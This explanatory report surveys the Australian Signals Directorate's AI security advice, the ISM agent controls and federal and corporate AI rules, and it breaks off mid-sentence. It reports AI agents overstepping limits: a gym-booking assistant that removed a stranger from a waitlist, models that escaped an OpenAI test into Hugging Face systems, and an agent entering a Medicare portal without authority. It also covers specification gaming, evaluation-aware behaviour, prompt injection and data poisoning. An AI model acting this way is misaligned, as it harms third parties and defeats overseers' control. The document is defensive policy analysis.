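# The Australian Signals Directorate's AI security advice and its place in Australian AI policy

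## What ASD advises on AI, and which agencies share the field

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) is Australia's agency for cyber security and signals intelligence (the collection of foreign communications). Its Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC) publishes security advice and receives reports of cyber incidents. In January 2024 the ACSC released general guidance on using artificial intelligence securely. By November 2026 ASD had added more than a dozen publications, updates and alerts on AI, some about using it safely within an organisation and others about attackers who use it. Nearly all of this is advice that most readers are not required to follow.

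Other federal bodies make the rules. Suppose a government department wants to use an AI agent (an AI system that takes actions through software tools with little step-by-step direction). It would look to ASD for technical advice, to the Department of Home Affairs for security requirements and to the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) for rules on how government uses AI. A private company deals with a different set of bodies.

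| Body | Job on paper | Advises, sets rules or enforces |
|---|---|---|
| ASD, through the ACSC | Publishes cyber security advice, receives incident reports, writes the Information Security Manual (ISM), a catalogue of security controls | Advises |
| Department of Home Affairs | Runs the Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF), the security requirements for government entities | Sets rules for government |
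| National Cyber Security Coordinator | Coordinates the government's response to major cyber incidents | Coordinates |
| DTA | Writes the policy and technical criteria for government use of AI | Sets rules for government |
| Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Leads AI policy for companies, including the 2024 Voluntary AI Safety Standard | Advises |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | Tests advanced AI and advises regulators | Advises |

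Private companies answer mostly to regulators outside this table, such as the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which can take them to court. ASIC repeated ASD's warnings about advanced AI models in an open letter to industry, according to *Government bodies and regulators sound warnings on developments in Artificial Intelligence* from the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD). Repeating advice this way can give it more influence without making it law, since a company that ignored it may later have to explain why to a regulator that endorsed it.

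The agencies' jobs also overlap more than the table suggests. According to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*, Home Affairs told agencies in a PSPF advisory to respond to faster, AI-assisted attacks by fixing neglected basics, and referred them to ASD's ISM and its Essential Eight baseline security measures. On AI agents, there are now at least three sets of federal publications. ASD has its own, and DTA's *Agentic AI addendum introduction* covers continuous monitoring of agents and their secure decommissioning. The Department of Industry commissioned the Gradient Institute to study what can go wrong when agents from different organisations interact, and released the result as the AI Safety Institute's first publication, according to GovTechReview's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026).

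### The 2024 guidance

*Engaging with Artificial Intelligence* came out on 24 January 2024. In its announcement, *New guidance for engaging with artificial intelligence*, ASD said the paper was for medium businesses to large organisations. The ACSC worked on it with agencies from ten other countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, New Zealand, Germany, Israel, Japan, Norway, Singapore and Sweden. The paper covers using AI systems, and ASD refers developers to separate joint guidelines for building them.

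ASD and its partners describe several threats, some of which require an attacker. Data poisoning is tampering with the data a model learns from, so that it learns wrong patterns and gives inaccurate, biased or malicious output. The original text from ASD (2024) used the example of Microsoft's 2016 chatbot Tay, which trained on its conversations and began abusing other people after users fed it abuse.

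Input manipulation happens later, when the model is in use. In a prompt injection, someone inserts malicious instructions into what the system reads to take control of its output. An adversarial example is an input crafted to make the system misjudge it. ASD gives the example of a music-sharing service that screens uploads for copyright. A user speeds up a protected song slightly so that it passes the automated check, but listeners still recognise the tune.

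Model stealing means querying a system enough times to build an approximate copy from its answers. ASD gives the example of a competitor that copies an insurer's quoting model to avoid the cost of developing its own. A related attack extracts the training data. In November 2023, researchers found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word forever made it output memorised training data, including personal information, far more often than usual.

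Two other dangers on the list don't require an attacker. A generative model can hallucinate, producing false statements that look like facts. ASD cites a New York lawyer who filed a brief containing at least six invented cases. Staff can also enter personal or commercially sensitive information into an outside AI service, whose owner may then train models on it.

The mitigations are twelve questions for an organisation to ask itself. Most would suit any computer system, such as whether the organisation requires phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication, limits privileged accounts, keeps logs and has a plan for incidents. A few are specific to AI. An organisation should back up the model and its training data so that it can restore a clean copy and retrain after a poisoning attack. It should check for data drift, the growing gap between the data the model was trained on and the data it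 receives in use. It should also watch for rapid, repetitive prompts, which can be a sign of automated injection attempts.

The document takes this form because ASD and its partners observed that there were "limited regulations to ensure AI systems are secure" and concluded that organisations had to weigh the risks carefully for themselves.

### Advice on AI agents

The 2024 text was written for AI use in which a person asks a system a question and reads the answer. By 2026, AI use had gone beyond this, and the number of publications had grown. ASD issued guidance for small businesses in January that year, then addressed AI agents and attackers who use capable models.

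The longest treatment of agents is ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published on 1 May 2026 for readers in government, critical infrastructure and industry. ASD wrote it with cyber security agencies in the other Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand), Australia's closest intelligence partners. Its main recommendation is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. This is in tension with the document's opening, where the agencies note that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, because few tasks in those fields are low-risk.

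The agencies sort the dangers into five groups. One group, privilege risks, comes from giving an agent more access than its job requires. In their scenario, a procurement agent can reach the finance system, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool the agent uses inherits all that access, then alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out the actions.

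Design and configuration risks come from choices at set-up. If a system checks an agent's permissions only when it starts, the agent can keep using them long after they should have expired. Structural risks come from connecting agents to one another. One agent's hallucination becomes another's input, so a small fault can spread through the whole system. Accountability risks appear after damage is done, when logs are scattered and investigators cannot tell which agent's decision caused it.

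Behaviour risks can arise without an attacker or a faulty set-up. In specification gaming, an agent follows its instructions as written but defeats their purpose. For example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might switch off security updates because they require reboots. The agencies add that models may behave differently when being evaluated, which weakens the assurance that testing provides.

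The recommendations cover design, development, deployment and operation, and run to well over a hundred items. The central ones are these:

- Each agent gets its own cryptographic identity, the minimum privileges for its task, and short-lived credentials in place of permanent ones. The system checks its authority again at every request.
- A human approves any action with high impact or a high cost of error, such as a system reset or the deletion of critical records. The designers or operators decide which actions need approval; the agent does not.
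- Agents cannot write to the logs that record their own behaviour, and a request to delete logs waits until a person has reviewed it.
- Organisations roll agents out in phases, widen their autonomy as evidence accumulates, and keep the means to reverse what an agent has done.
- When an agent is uncertain, it stops and refers the matter to a person.

The agencies are fairly candid about the weak points of this approach. Agents can act faster than people can monitor them, and their logs can be too large and repetitive to be of much use. Gaps in current evaluation methods make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". The agencies therefore close by advising readers to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency. That is a reasonable position for a security agency, though buyers who follow the advice would give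 up a good part of what vendors are selling them.

An extreme case followed within three months. On 24 July ASD (2026) commented on an OpenAI test of its models' hacking ability. The models had got out of their test environment, partly through a previously unknown flaw in third-party software, and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. ASD stressed that OpenAI had deliberately run the test without the safeguards it applies in normal use. ASD's advice repeated nearly all of the May list: minimum permissions, human approval, monitoring, isolation and gradual deployment.

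### The gym-booking agent

A much smaller episode is a better test of the advice because it involved an ordinary task. On 10 August 2026, ABC News reported that a user's AI assistant had made unapproved changes in an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant had also removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's explicit approval, and it could not undo the removal.

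ASD (2026) responded the next day and placed the episode in the May guidance's category of goal misalignment and unintended behaviour, with specification gaming as the mechanism. The user got the place they wanted in a class, but at a stranger's expense. ASD added that ambiguous instructions, poorly enforced boundaries and exploitable software weaknesses make such results more likely.

It advised three groups. Individuals should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, without giving them broad access or decision-making authority, and a person should review and approve the agents' actions, particularly when other people or outside services are involved. Organisations that run online services should expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses quickly and at scale. Developers of websites and online services should scan their software for vulnerabilities and properly authenticate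 users.

The first piece of advice would not have helped here, because booking a gym class is about as low-risk a task as anyone could give an agent. The problem was how the assistant did it. An approval step might have caught this if the assistant had stopped to show its user that it was about to drop someone from the list. But whether an assistant stops at that point depends on the company that built it, and a consumer can do little beyond choosing another product. The gym also contributed, since its system evidently accepted changes that a customer should not have been able to make. ASD has promised further guidance for individuals, who were not the main audience for the May document.

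### Advice on attackers who use AI

Alongside the work on agents, ASD warned that AI had changed the pace of attacks. It published a first note on the most capable models on 9 April and an update on 8 May about what they probably can and cannot do. In June, ASD's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026) warned that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation, so an organisation's assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated within months.

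ASD's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026), published on 6 July, gives practical instructions to government, critical infrastructure providers and large enterprises. ASD expects attackers to use AI to find vulnerabilities, write working exploits within hours and strike many victims at once. It also expects them to chain several minor flaws into a serious breach, which makes the common practice of fixing the worst flaws first and leaving the rest for later riskier. ASD therefore tells organisations to rapidly patch or mitigate vulnerabilities of all severities in internet-facing services, and to do so automatically where a bad patch would do little harm or be easy to roll back.

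Fast patching sometimes breaks things, so ASD advises directors or executives to formally accept a higher risk of brief outages. It says they should accept less risk from internet-facing services that vendors no longer support, and quickly remove or replace them. It also says a named executive should be accountable for both the threat from attackers who use AI and the organisation's own use of it. This advice to leaders is probably the most useful part of the document, because a security team that takes a website offline to patch it needs to know beforehand that its superiors will back it.

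Much of the rest is established practice at a faster tempo. Organisations should:

- list every internet-facing service daily and remove the unnecessary ones;
- separate those services from each other and from the corporate network, and give their accounts the fewest privileges that will do;
- verify that these controls actually work;
- keep recent, tested backups that an attacker cannot alter or delete;
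- rehearse emergencies, including whether they can quickly block network traffic and reset every user's password.

ASD also suggests using AI under human supervision to look for flaws in an organisation's own code and to help analyse logs.

The two documents are in some tension. In May ASD wanted a person to check consequential automated actions before they were taken, and in July it wanted automated responses because people are too slow. The July text resolves this by limiting automatic response to actions that are pre-approved, narrow in scope and reversible. *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, a companion publication from May, similarly presents AI as a real help to defenders, but one that can open new routes for attack if it has excessive access or acts without adequate safeguards (ASD, 2026).

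In August, ASD released a version for boards, written with the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD). AICD (2026) lists questions for directors to ask management, such as which parts of the business an advanced model would expose first, and whether the company has put off fixing old systems because the danger seemed slight. The guidance also raises foreign ownership, control or influence over suppliers, which iTnews highlighted in its headline, *Foreign control of AI vendors a board-level risk, ASD says*. ASD and AICD concede that many smaller companies and charities will not manage every step.

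### Harnesses and test environments

ASD published guidance on AI model harnesses on 13 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Signals Directorate published updated guidance on AI model harnesses' impact* (2026). A harness is the software around a model that plans its tasks, gives it tools, checks its output and coordinates it with other models. ASD (2026) argued that a good harness can matter as much as the model inside it, and that mid-tier models in a capable harness can match the results of the best ones. Its examples include a Microsoft system that coordinates more than 100 specialised agents to find and prove software flaws.

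This is good news for defenders, who can do without access to the most restricted models. ASD acknowledged that attackers can too. It thanked Anthropic, Cisco, Microsoft and OpenAI, which made four of the five harnesses described in the update, for their consultation on it. A reader choosing a product should know about this connection, though it does not make the argument wrong.

Guidance on ASD's site in September covered how a harness, the software around a model, affects security, governance and operational risk in agentic systems. iTnews reported on it under the headline *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed*. If a model can never reliably separate its owner's instructions from hostile text in an email or a web page, the harness has to provide the protection by limiting which tools the model can reach and what it can do without permission. ASD also issued an alert that month,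 *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations*.

The newest publication, ASD's *Securing AI testing environments* of 12 November, covers tests of AI hacking ability, including tests with a model's safeguards reduced or switched off, as in the OpenAI test in July. ASD advises testers to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools or network access, to issue short-lived credentials that they can revoke quickly, and to rehearse an emergency shutdown. It warns against relying only on prompts or the model's own safeguards.

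### Where the advice stops

None of these publications legally binds a private company on its own. The May guidance ends with a disclaimer that it is general material and not legal advice, and it excludes liability for losses from relying on it. ASD cannot fine a company for going against its advice by giving an agent unrestricted access to its finance system.

Government entities are in a different position, because a recommendation can move from guidance into the ISM and become binding through the PSPF. ASD keeps adding controls to the ISM. Its *ISM September 2026 changes* (2026), for example, introduced a control recommending that an organisation keep its own log of all access by a service provider to its systems, in a form the provider cannot modify or delete. The May guidance applies much the same idea to agents by denying them write access to logs. Home Affairs can also issue orders.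 A news item alongside GovTechReview's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) notes that the department issued a mandatory Direction to government entities after an incident involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

ASD's advice also deals with other values only where they affect security. The May guidance, for example, lists bias alongside data drift among the anomalies that operators should monitor, but includes no test for whether an agent's decisions treat people fairly. In ASD's advice, accountability means being able to trace an action and naming someone inside the organisation who answers for it. ASD's statement does not address how the customer who lost a place on the gym's waiting list could get it back, or whether the gym, the other customer or the maker of the assistant owed an apology or compensation. Those questions fall to consumer,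 privacy and discrimination law, and to the AI policies of the DTA and the Department of Industry.

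## The security and AI rules that bind government agencies

Two sets of rules apply when a federal agency wants to use an AI system. The older set covers security. ASD writes the controls in the ISM, and Home Affairs uses the PSPF to require agencies to apply them. The newer set is the DTA's Policy for the responsible use of AI in government (the AI use policy), which covers how agencies assess each use of AI and take responsibility for it. Both sets apply to non-corporate Commonwealth entities, the departments and agencies that are legally part of the Commonwealth.

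### How ISM advice becomes an obligation

The ISM is advice by default. ASD explains in the manual's introduction, *Using the cyber security framework* (2026), that nobody has to comply unless legislation or a direction from a lawful authority compels them. The PSPF, which Home Affairs reviews every year, requires agencies to comply. The department issued the current PSPF on 1 July 2026, according to its *PSPF Annual Release* (2026). The PSPF is government policy, not legislation, as the law firm Mallesons notes in *The Protective Security Policy Framework has been updated* (2025), so it binds a private supplier only through the supplier's contract with an agency.

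ASD's method for applying the manual has six steps:

1. Define the system: its boundary, how much the organisation depends on it and what a compromise would do.
2. Select controls. ASD marks each one for the kinds of system it suits, from non-classified up to TOP SECRET, and the agency tailors the list to its own risks.
3. Implement the controls and record any departure from the plan.
4. Have an assessor check that they work as intended.
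5. Authorise the system. A senior official reads the assessment and decides whether to accept the remaining risk.
6. Monitor the system, and reconsider the risk after a major incident or a major change to its architecture.

An earlier version of the PSPF made this method a rule. The Attorney-General's Department's *Policy update*, issued when that department ran the framework, based the authorisation of systems on the six steps and told entities to consider all of the ISM's controls. In an audit of Defence, the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) quotes the same policy's requirement that entities only process information on a system that the responsible authority has authorised. *IRAP Authorisation Package*, by Cybernion, a company that writes about these assessments for suppliers, describes the rule as still in force.

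An agency must therefore go through the process, but it doesn't have to adopt every control. It can leave out a control on AI agents if the authorising officer accepts the reason. The authorising officer is the agency's chief information security officer (CISO) or a delegate for systems up to SECRET, and the head of ASD for TOP SECRET systems. The officer can approve a system indefinitely, limit what it does, set an expiry date or refuse approval.

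The PSPF is stricter than the ISM's introduction about who may assess a system. ASD lets an organisation use its own assessors for most systems, but Home Affairs requires an outside assessor from ASD's Infosec Registered Assessors Program (IRAP) for outsourced and cloud services.

Agencies also assess their own compliance with the PSPF each year and report the result to Home Affairs. If something can't wait for the next PSPF release, the department's Secretary can issue a Direction, which the head of every entity must follow. Home Affairs' *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF* includes a February 2025 order to block and remove products made by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. After the Medicare incident in 2026, Home Affairs issued another Direction ordering agencies to reduce the risks from vulnerable legacy systems.

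### What the ISM now requires of AI systems

ASD has added AI controls to its Information Security Manual (ISM) over several editions, and the current one is dated September 2026. In December 2025 it added controls on sensitive data and content filtering. ASD's *March 2026 changes* (2026) introduced a principle that makes the board or executive committee accountable for keeping AI secure, controllable and under human supervision. The June edition added four more AI controls, according to Cybernion's *ISM June 2026 changes* (2026). In that edition, ASD also began recommending that organisations use AI in their own defence, as IDM observed in *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence*.

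The September edition has the most to do with agents. These are the main controls that name AI, most of them from ASD's *September 2026 changes* (2026):

| Control | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| ISM-2093 | Restrict AI applications' access to sensitive data |
| ISM-2094 | Filter content to detect and block exposure of sensitive data and improper output |
| ISM-2113 | Require human approval before an AI application takes a sensitive or high-impact action |
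| ISM-2133 | Give each agent its own identity, separate from staff accounts and other agents |
| ISM-2134, 2135 | Keep a register of agents with each one's owner, purpose, credentials, tools and data access |
| ISM-2156 | Limit each agent to the tools, functions and permissions it needs |
| ISM-2157 | Limit each tool call to what both the user and the agent's task permit |
| ISM-2158 | Treat outside content as untrusted throughout, even after checking and cleaning it |
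| ISM-2159 | Log every tool call, external request and output centrally |

Suppose a clerk who can open payroll files asks an agent to sort correspondence. Under ISM-2157, the agent cannot open the payroll files, because its task does not need them. It also cannot open a folder that the clerk has no right to see, even if the task covers that folder.

ISM-2158 follows from ASD's view that prompt injection cannot be fixed. A letter from the public may contain hidden instructions, so nothing in it should be able to change the agent's permissions or switch off an approval step.

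ASD also tightened ISM-2113 in September, which had previously covered actions that an organisation had defined as risky. It now covers "sensitive or high-impact actions", although agencies still have to decide which actions those are.

Many general controls also apply. A service provider may connect only at times the agency has approved, using approved tools and network addresses. Software should use short-lived credentials and never share them with other applications. Agencies should look for vulnerabilities and run penetration tests (simulated attacks) before deployment and then every six months. In the previous edition, the interval for tests was one year. Under ASD's *Guidelines for procurement and outsourcing* (2026), buyers should consider a supplier's legal jurisdiction, governance and privacy practices as well as its security.

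One general control, *ISM-1570*, is slower than the rest. According to an unofficial copy, it requires outsourced cloud services to have an IRAP assessment at least every 24 months, against the latest ISM edition available when the assessment begins or a later one. A supplier that began its assessment in August 2026 could comply and still not be assessed against September's agent controls until 2028. An agency can require an earlier check in the contract or as a condition of authorisation.

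### Home Affairs on frontier AI

In May 2026, Home Affairs issued a PSPF advisory on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models available, and told agencies to fix neglected basics. The *Policy Advisory* (2026) warns of a "vulnerability storm", in which these models make known flaws, old systems and poor security habits more dangerous.

Agencies "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models" to stay protected, according to the advisory, quoted by iTnews. The advice is to first fix their configurations, remove unnecessary routes into their networks and deal with ageing systems. ASD's attached maturity model puts AI for cyber defence after that work. New Zealand's cyber security agency, the NCSC, adapted the advice for its own readers in *Cyber readiness in the frontier AI era*.

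iTnews calls the advisory mandatory for agencies, but Home Affairs' *Protective Security Policy Advisories under the PSPF* describes all such advisories as guidance products. Most likely, the advisory creates no new duty and points to duties that the PSPF already imposes. One of these is to implement the Essential Eight, a set of measures that includes prompt patching, multi-factor authentication and regular backups. ASD grades each measure by maturity level, and the PSPF requires Level Two.

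The advice on models seems right for most agencies. A better model will find more flaws, but that helps little if an agency cannot patch the flaws it already knows about. The argument is weaker for the few agencies that write a lot of their own software, because ASD suggests using AI to search an organisation's code.

### The AI use policy

The first version took effect on 1 September 2024, and its requirements were fairly light. Agencies had 90 days to name accountable officials, who had to tell the DTA about any new high-risk use, as InnovationAus reported in *New govt AI use policy mandates accountability*. Agencies had until the end of February 2025 to publish a transparency statement on how they use AI, according to iTnews' *Gov agencies have six months to disclose how they use AI*.

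Version 2.0 replaced it on 15 December 2025. It keeps the earlier duties and adds these:

| New duty | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Adopt a strategic position on AI and communicate it to staff | 15 June 2026 |
| Name an accountable owner for each use case in scope and keep a register of them | December 2026 |
| Complete an impact assessment before deploying an in-scope use case | December 2026 |
| Train all staff in responsible AI use | December 2026 |
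| Set up processes for AI incidents, and ways for staff and the public to report concerns | December 2026 |

The dates come from the DTA's announcement of 12 January 2026 and the DTA's *Strategy and oversight*. Under those dates, most of the new duties were not yet due at the start of December 2026.

A use case is one specific application of AI. It is in scope if, for example, a failure could cause more than insignificant harm, the AI will materially influence administrative decisions, or the public may interact with the AI without human review. The agency then rates both the inherent risk and the residual risk. The DTA's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) defines inherent risk as the level of risk with only existing standard controls in place, and residual risk as the risk that remains after new safeguards.

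When a use case has a high inherent risk rating, the DTA's *AI use case impact assessment* requires its owner to report the reasons and proposed safeguards to the accountable official, and a governance body or senior executive to oversee the project. The accountable official must also notify the DTA, which uses these notices to track high-risk projects across government and help with safeguards. The DTA's *Standard for accountability* says the notice is not meant to stop the agency from going ahead.

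A separate AI technical standard, published in 2025, has more practical detail. RIMPA (2025), an association for records and information professionals, described it as a flexible guide to the whole life of an AI system. Agencies do not have to apply the standard, which runs to about a hundred pages, but the DTA's *Preparedness and operations* strongly recommends it, along with guidance on buying AI. The use case register must record whether the agency applied the standard fully, partially or not at all.

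The policy does not apply to the defence portfolio or the national intelligence community. The DTA's *Implementation* lists ASD by name among the exempt bodies, as the DTA did in 2024. Home Affairs is exempt only for its intelligence role. Exempt bodies may adopt parts of the policy voluntarily. ASD therefore does not have to publish a transparency statement about its own AI, even though it advises the rest of government on AI security. Secrecy explains much of this exemption, but perhaps not all of it, since a short statement about office software would reveal little.

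This policy has limited links to the security rules. The DTA's *Appendix A* lists ASD's January 2024 guidance, *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*, among related frameworks. The DTA uses the PSPF's definition of "security classified information" in its test for which uses are in scope. Agencies must handle AI incidents in line with their existing process for technology incidents, and the impact assessment includes security.

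The government says the policy is meant to work this way. In *New policy for the use of AI in government* (2024), the minister, Katy Gallagher, said it was designed to "complement and strengthen - not duplicate" existing frameworks, and version 2.0 repeats the phrase. Agencies must apply it alongside those frameworks. One practical reason for this is that ASD revises the ISM several times a year, so any controls the DTA copied into its policy would soon be out of date. But each agency then has to fit the two sets of rules together itself.

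### A hypothetical case: a supplier's agent and sensitive documents

A hypothetical department receives thousands of grant applications containing companies' business plans. It wants an outside supplier's AI agent to read and file the applications and draft replies. The documents are marked OFFICIAL: Sensitive, which is for information whose release could do limited damage. This marking is just below PROTECTED, the lowest security classification.

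Staff could not simply paste the applications into a public chatbot. Federal guidance allows public generative AI tools for OFFICIAL information but not for OFFICIAL: Sensitive, as Mallesons explains in *Not sensitive?*. The department would need a service under contract, and each set of rules would ask something different of it:

| Instrument | What it demands | Who signs or answers |
|---|---|---|
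| PSPF Direction on foreign ownership | Identify, manage and report the risk of foreign control over the supplier | Head of the department |
| PSPF and ISM | IRAP assessment, then authorisation before the agent handles any documents | Department's CISO or a delegate |
| ISM controls on agents | Separate identity, entry in the agent register, minimum permissions, human approval, central logs | The same CISO, as part of the authorisation |
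| AI use policy | Impact assessment and an entry in the use case register | Approving officer for the assessment; accountable owner for the use case |
| AI technical standard | Recommended only | Nobody has to sign; the register records how far the department applied it |

ASD has the CISO of the organisation that receives the service decide whether to accept the security risk, so the supplier cannot accept it on the department's behalf.

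The demands overlap. The department would rate the risks of the same agent twice, once for security and once for its wider effects. It would keep two registers, one listing the agent's credentials and tools and the other its purpose and risk ratings. Both processes cover supervision, and the DTA's guidance suggests recording who can stop the system. A sensible department would gather the evidence once and use it for both processes.

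The gaps are harder to fix. The CISO accepts the security risks, and the approving officer approves an assessment that also covers fairness, privacy and the other ethics principles. The DTA warns that its assessment tool does not authorise a proposed use of AI. Nobody has to sign a single statement that the agent is both secure and suitable for judging grant applications. A department could ask one senior executive to do so, but for a medium-risk project the policy only calls for considering extra oversight of this kind.

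The AI use policy's scope is another weak point. The policy automatically covers AI designed to use security classified information, which under the PSPF means PROTECTED and above, so the marking on these documents would not trigger it by itself. It also covers personal and sensitive data as the Privacy Act defines them, but a company's business plan may not contain any. The department would probably still find the agent in scope, because a leak could do more than insignificant harm to an applicant, but that depends on the department's own judgement.

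The supplier may also replace the model inside the agent after everyone has signed. ASD treats a major architectural change as a reason to reassess the risk, and the DTA suggests using the contract to obtain information about vendors' updates. Whether a new model counts as a major change is open to argument, so the department would do well to settle that in the contract and include a right to advance notice and a fresh test.

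If the supplier used the agent to open files without authority, the department would treat that as a cyber security incident under the ISM. It would be an AI incident under the DTA's definition only if it led to certain kinds of harm, such as harm from a breach of privacy obligations. The same event could therefore count as an incident under one reporting process but not the other.

### How well agencies comply

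In the 2024–25 PSPF assessment, 92% of entities reported effective compliance overall and 79% reported it for technology security, according to ASD's *Progress ongoing to improve the Australian Government's cyber resilience*.

The Essential Eight results are much worse. The PSPF requires entities to reach Maturity Level Two. Only 22% did so in 2025, compared with 15% in 2024 and 25% in 2023, as GovTech Review reported in *Cybersecurity in federal agencies improving but more work needed* (2026). Part of the fall in 2024 is probably because ASD made the test harder in late 2023.

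These two sets of figures are hard to reconcile. If they cover much the same agencies, more than half rated their technology security as effective while falling short of Level Two. The PSPF rating covers more than the Essential Eight, which explains some of the difference. Another explanation is that agencies assess themselves. IDM's *Legacy IT Still Blocking Government Cyber Uplift* reports that Home Affairs plans a pilot to verify agencies' assessments because of what the department's report calls "optimism bias".

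Comparisons over time may soon get harder. Gliddon (2026) reported in *ASD evolves Essential Eight, introduces new Essentials series* that ASD is developing a new Essentials series, starting with office and business IT. Consultation ran from 15 June to 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Evolution of Essential Eight cybersecurity framework* (2026).

*Cyber Security Readiness for the 2026 Census* (2026), an ANAO audit published in May, found that the Australian Bureau of Statistics had planned security for the Census without properly considering the rest of its computer network. As a result, the bureau discovered serious vulnerabilities late and needed extra experts for longer than expected. The ANAO had seen similar problems before the 2021 Census.

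The auditors also found that oversight committees did not always receive current or accurate information about cyber risks. This matters for the whole authorisation system because an official who accepts a risk relies on others' reports about it. The ANAO did not test the controls itself. It credited the bureau with responding quickly. The bureau accepted all four recommendations and had completed two when it replied.

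There is less evidence about the AI use policy, and most of it comes from the agencies' own transparency statements. ANU Cybernetics, a group at the Australian National University, tracks changes to these statements. The Australian Office of Financial Management, which manages government debt, updated its statement on 12 June 2026 and promised stronger monitoring as its use of AI grows. Department of Finance staff must complete training before they get access to the department's internal AI system. The statements show what an agency intends, but outsiders cannot tell from them whether a particular assessment took place. The use case registers would be more informative, but agencies have to share them only with the DTA.

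## The rules for companies, from a voluntary standard to a planned regulator

Private companies have no equivalent of the PSPF or the AI use policy. In September 2024 the government published a voluntary standard and proposed making most of it law for high-risk AI. It dropped the proposal in December 2025, and in November 2026 it announced binding rules for a much smaller group of companies. The ordinary law on privacy, consumer protection and directors' duties applied throughout.

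### The ten voluntary guardrails

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the Voluntary AI Safety Standard on 5 September 2024. The standard covers every organisation in the AI supply chain, but its first version was mainly for deployers, the organisations that use an AI system to provide a product or service. Most Australian businesses that use AI are deployers, and consultation had suggested that deployers had the greatest need for guidance.

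The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) contains ten guardrails:

1. Make someone in the leadership accountable for AI, with a strategy and training.
2. Assess and manage risks for as long as the system is in use.
3. Protect AI systems and govern the quality and origin of their data.
4. Test systems before deployment and monitor them afterwards.
5. Keep people able to intervene.
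6. Tell people when AI makes a decision, talks to them or generates content.
7. Give affected people a way to challenge the use of AI or its results.
8. Share information with other organisations in the supply chain.
9. Keep records that let outsiders check compliance.
10. Consult the people affected, with attention to safety, diversity, inclusion and fairness.

Much of this lies outside ASD's field. In one of the standard's worked examples, a fictional manufacturer builds a camera system to spot hazards on the factory floor. The company requires the system to detect more than 90% of hazards, keep false alarms below 30% of its work stoppages, and understand spoken commands at least 90% of the time across different accents. Early tests produce too many false alarms because the lighting and camera angles differ from those in the training data. The company fixes that, but new machinery later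 creates hazards that are new to the system, and several near misses follow. None of these problems involved an attack, so an organisation that had followed only security advice could have missed them all.

### What guardrail 3 takes from ASD

Guardrail 3 covers security. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The 10 guardrails*, an organisation should check whether its cyber security and data governance still work once AI is involved. It should revise its privacy policies to cover what AI systems collect, including for training, and work out who holds the rights to the data it uses. For each system, it should record where the training and test data came from, how good the data needs to be, and how it has applied the Australian Privacy Principles, the core rules of the Privacy Act. It should also write security and data requirements into its suppliers' contracts.

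Under the standard, an organisation should set up a process for applying ASD's Essential Eight maturity model to its AI systems, then document how it has done so for each one, including those from outside suppliers. The Essential Eight is the only ASD work in the standard's references, even though ASD had published *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence* seven months earlier. The department's list of organisations that reviewed the draft includes the DTA and the consumer regulator, but not ASD.

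The Essential Eight was a weak choice for a standard about AI because it protects the computers an AI system runs on. A company could apply all eight strategies and still have an assistant that obeys instructions hidden in a customer's email. Other parts of the standard fill some of the gap. Records of where data came from make data poisoning easier to trace, and guardrail 4 calls for adversarial testing of general-purpose systems. But readers would have had to find ASD's paper separately to learn how attackers manipulate AI.

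### The shorter guidance of October 2025

On 21 October 2025 the National AI Centre, part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, published *Guidance for AI Adoption* as the successor to the voluntary standard. The department said industry had asked for clearer and simpler advice. The guidance condenses the standard's ten guardrails into six practices: decide who is accountable, understand impacts, manage risks, share essential information, test and monitor, and maintain human control. It has a short version for organisations new to AI and a detailed one for specialists, and it covers developers as well as deployers.

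Security no longer has its own heading and is now part of testing and monitoring. Under the short version, organisations should extend their existing cyber security practices to AI and stress-test their systems. They should already have a security framework, which the guidance does not replace.

In the detailed version, the National AI Centre again relies on the Essential Eight. It adds that security processes should cover AI systems that unintentionally expose sensitive information or bypass security controls, and that organisations should monitor for leaks of personal data. The security practice no longer includes a separate record of how the organisation applied the Essential Eight to each system.

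Developers of general-purpose models face the larger change. Their safety evaluations should expand as a model becomes more capable, and could test its hacking ability, resistance to manipulated prompts and knowledge of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. An independent reviewer, who may be internal, should check the methods and results. Developers should also control access to model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model.

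The centre justified this extra care by warning that a chatbot that can write code "could potentially produce malware and autonomously hack into critical systems". Eight months later, an OpenAI agent entered a Medicare statistics portal without authority. The guidance had described roughly this kind of danger, but developers did not have to follow it.

### The guardrails that were meant to become law

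The department released the voluntary standard and a proposals paper on mandatory guardrails on the same day. It wanted companies to treat the standard as preparation, and told them the standard indicated what future legislation might look like.

The proposed law would have covered AI put to high-risk uses and highly capable general-purpose models. Developers or deployers would have judged whether a use was high-risk by how severe and widespread its possible harm could be to people's rights, health, safety or legal position, to groups, and to society or the economy. A system that screens job applicants might qualify, while one that suggests when to reorder stock probably would not. The department included highly capable general-purpose models because nobody can foresee everything that people will do with them.

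The first nine proposed mandatory guardrails closely matched the voluntary ones. The tenth voluntary guardrail calls for consulting affected people, but the tenth mandatory one would have required a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system met the other guardrails. This would have demanded much more of companies, which under the voluntary standard keep records that could support such a check but don't have to pass one.

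The paper offered three ways to legislate:

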